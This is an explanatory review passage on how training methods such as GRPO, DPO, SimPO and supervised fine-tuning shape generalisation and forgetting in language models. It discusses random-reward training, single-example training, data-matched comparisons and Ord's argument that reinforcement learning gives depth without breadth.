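SimPO is an offline preference loss similar to DPO, but it doesn't compare the model being trained with the starting model. GRPO and SimPO both used information about which answers were right and which were wrong, so the difference in forgetting came from the source of the responses.

This is also fairly direct evidence about how DPO and RLHF differ on tasks outside their training, and it suggests that offline preference training puts other abilities at greater risk. However, the "preferences" in this experiment recorded correctness instead of human judgement, another model wrote the wrong answers, and DPO's comparison with the starting model might have reduced the damage. Earlier comparisons don't settle the question. Ivison and colleagues found only a small difference on ordinary benchmarks, and Lin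 and colleagues tested how well DPO judges unfamiliar answers, not how well it writes them.

### Giving supervised training as much data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons with reinforcement learning gave supervised training too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on five maths benchmarks and twelve others in areas including science, planning and languages. Reinforcement learning raised the maths average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem did about as well on maths but worse on the other tests.

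Reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, however. The researchers therefore enlarged the supervised datasets step by step.

| Supervised training data | Responses | Results outside maths, compared with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | About 15,000 | Worse |
| As many correct solutions as in reinforcement learning | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
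| As many responses in total, right or wrong | About 138,000 | About equal or better |

The last step added about 98,000 responses with wrong final answers. Supervised training imitates wrong and correct responses in the same way, so the improvement can't have come from information about which answers were right. Hou, Zhang and colleagues suggest that failed attempts still contain sound intermediate steps. They also used a language model to identify the solution methods in the data, and found 138. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods. Models trained on these datasets used the rare methods more often and solved more questions with them on the tests outside maths.

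The source of the solutions also mattered. With one solution per problem, data from the model trained with reinforcement learning led to better results outside maths than data from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The best large dataset took 90% of its responses from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and training on it gave better results than reinforcement learning. Supervised training can therefore transfer what a model has learned through reinforcement learning, as it did in the experiment on forgetting. The result is weaker evidence that supervised training could replace reinforcement learning.

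Some of the scores also seem to reflect how models present their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the starting model scored 9.2%, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. Most questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. A score of 1.1% suggests that the scoring program often couldn't find a valid answer in the output, whether or not the model knew the right one.

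### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) tested training on a single problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in a critical review of such claims, cite a gain of 24.4 points on MATH-500 when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one example. If generalisation depended mainly on the amount of feedback, one example should produce almost no gain.

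If the answer to the problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, the answer key contains at most 10 bits of information, far too few to encode methods for solving hundreds of other problems. The model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed, and training made it use that knowledge more reliably.

The choice of problem can also carry information. A researcher who tries 1,000 candidates and keeps the best one adds up to 10 more bits. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one carefully selected maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem the researchers built to combine several subjects and skills worked better than any single natural one, and this approach outperformed training on larger datasets.

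Chandak and colleagues object that many reported gains from training are measured against a low baseline. If a few worked examples in the prompt can raise a model's score without any training, then training should at least beat that score before anyone credits it with better reasoning. The objection fits the view that such training brings out abilities the model already has, since examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights.

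### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, so on this model and test correct rewards added only 7.7 points.

The result doesn't hold for models in general. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer maths competition. The review describes three competing explanations.

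One explanation is that GRPO makes common behaviour more common, even when rewards are random. The algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of responses and limits how far each token's probability can move during those updates, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, so the upper limit never affects it, but the lower one can. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but the limit cancels some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so the token becomes more probable. *Spurious Rewards* argues that this strengthens habits from pretraining. For example, Qwen models often reason by writing program code, which is associated with higher accuracy on MATH-500. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with spurious rewards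 raised the share of answers with code from about 65% to over 90%.

Another explanation is contamination. If the test problems were in the pretraining data, a model may need only a little more training to recall the answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

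The third explanation is that strong models can improve under random rewards for other reasons. Its supporters calculate that the limit on token probabilities has too small an effect to act as a training signal, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that such training mainly changes how varied the policy's responses are. The studies behind the three explanations use different prompts, models and limits on the updates, so the question remains open.

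Later experiments show that the prompt matters even when the reward is random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on random strings of tokens, with random rewards. The results differed greatly depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string, and the same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. Two versions of a model could also learn differently from identical responses and rewards, depending on what each had learned before.

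A higher score after training therefore doesn't show that a model learned much from its feedback. Researchers can check whether it did by including a training run with random rewards, using models from several families, and testing on problems published after the model's pretraining.

### Depth without breadth

Ord, in his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that reinforcement learning supplies far less information per hour of computation than pretraining. He therefore expects models to keep improving greatly at the tasks developers train them on, but to gain fewer abilities in other areas. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically targeted, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, so progress on one test tended to come with progress in untested areas, a link he expects to weaken.

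His examples come from earlier game-playing systems. DeepMind had hoped that an agent trained on one Atari game would learn others more easily, but training on one usually made it harder to learn another. Its Go program couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child. But these agents learned without a pretrained language model, so they had no general knowledge to use.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning preserved other abilities but hardly improved them, as Ord would expect. But Hou, Zhang and colleagues' model gained 10 points outside maths after training only on maths, and training on a single maths problem was enough to improve results in three sciences. These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning helps only with the task it trains. However, some of the gain outside maths may come from better formatting,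 and most of these tests involve reasoning similar to that used in maths. They don't show a model acquiring an unrelated skill, which Ord expects to happen less often.

The cause he proposes is more doubtful. Supervised training on maths solutions supplies far more information than a pass-or-fail reward, but it transferred worse when the training data had one solution per problem. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more information led to broader abilities. Pretraining may have produced broad abilities because its texts covered many subjects, and reinforcement learning may produce narrower ones because developers mostly apply it where a program can check the answer.

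An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the subject fixed and changing only the amount of feedback. For example, researchers could train copies of one model on the same maths problems, some with a pass-or-fail reward and others with a teacher's score for every token, until they were equally good at maths. If Ord is right about the cause, the copies that received more feedback should do better in subjects that none of the copies practised.
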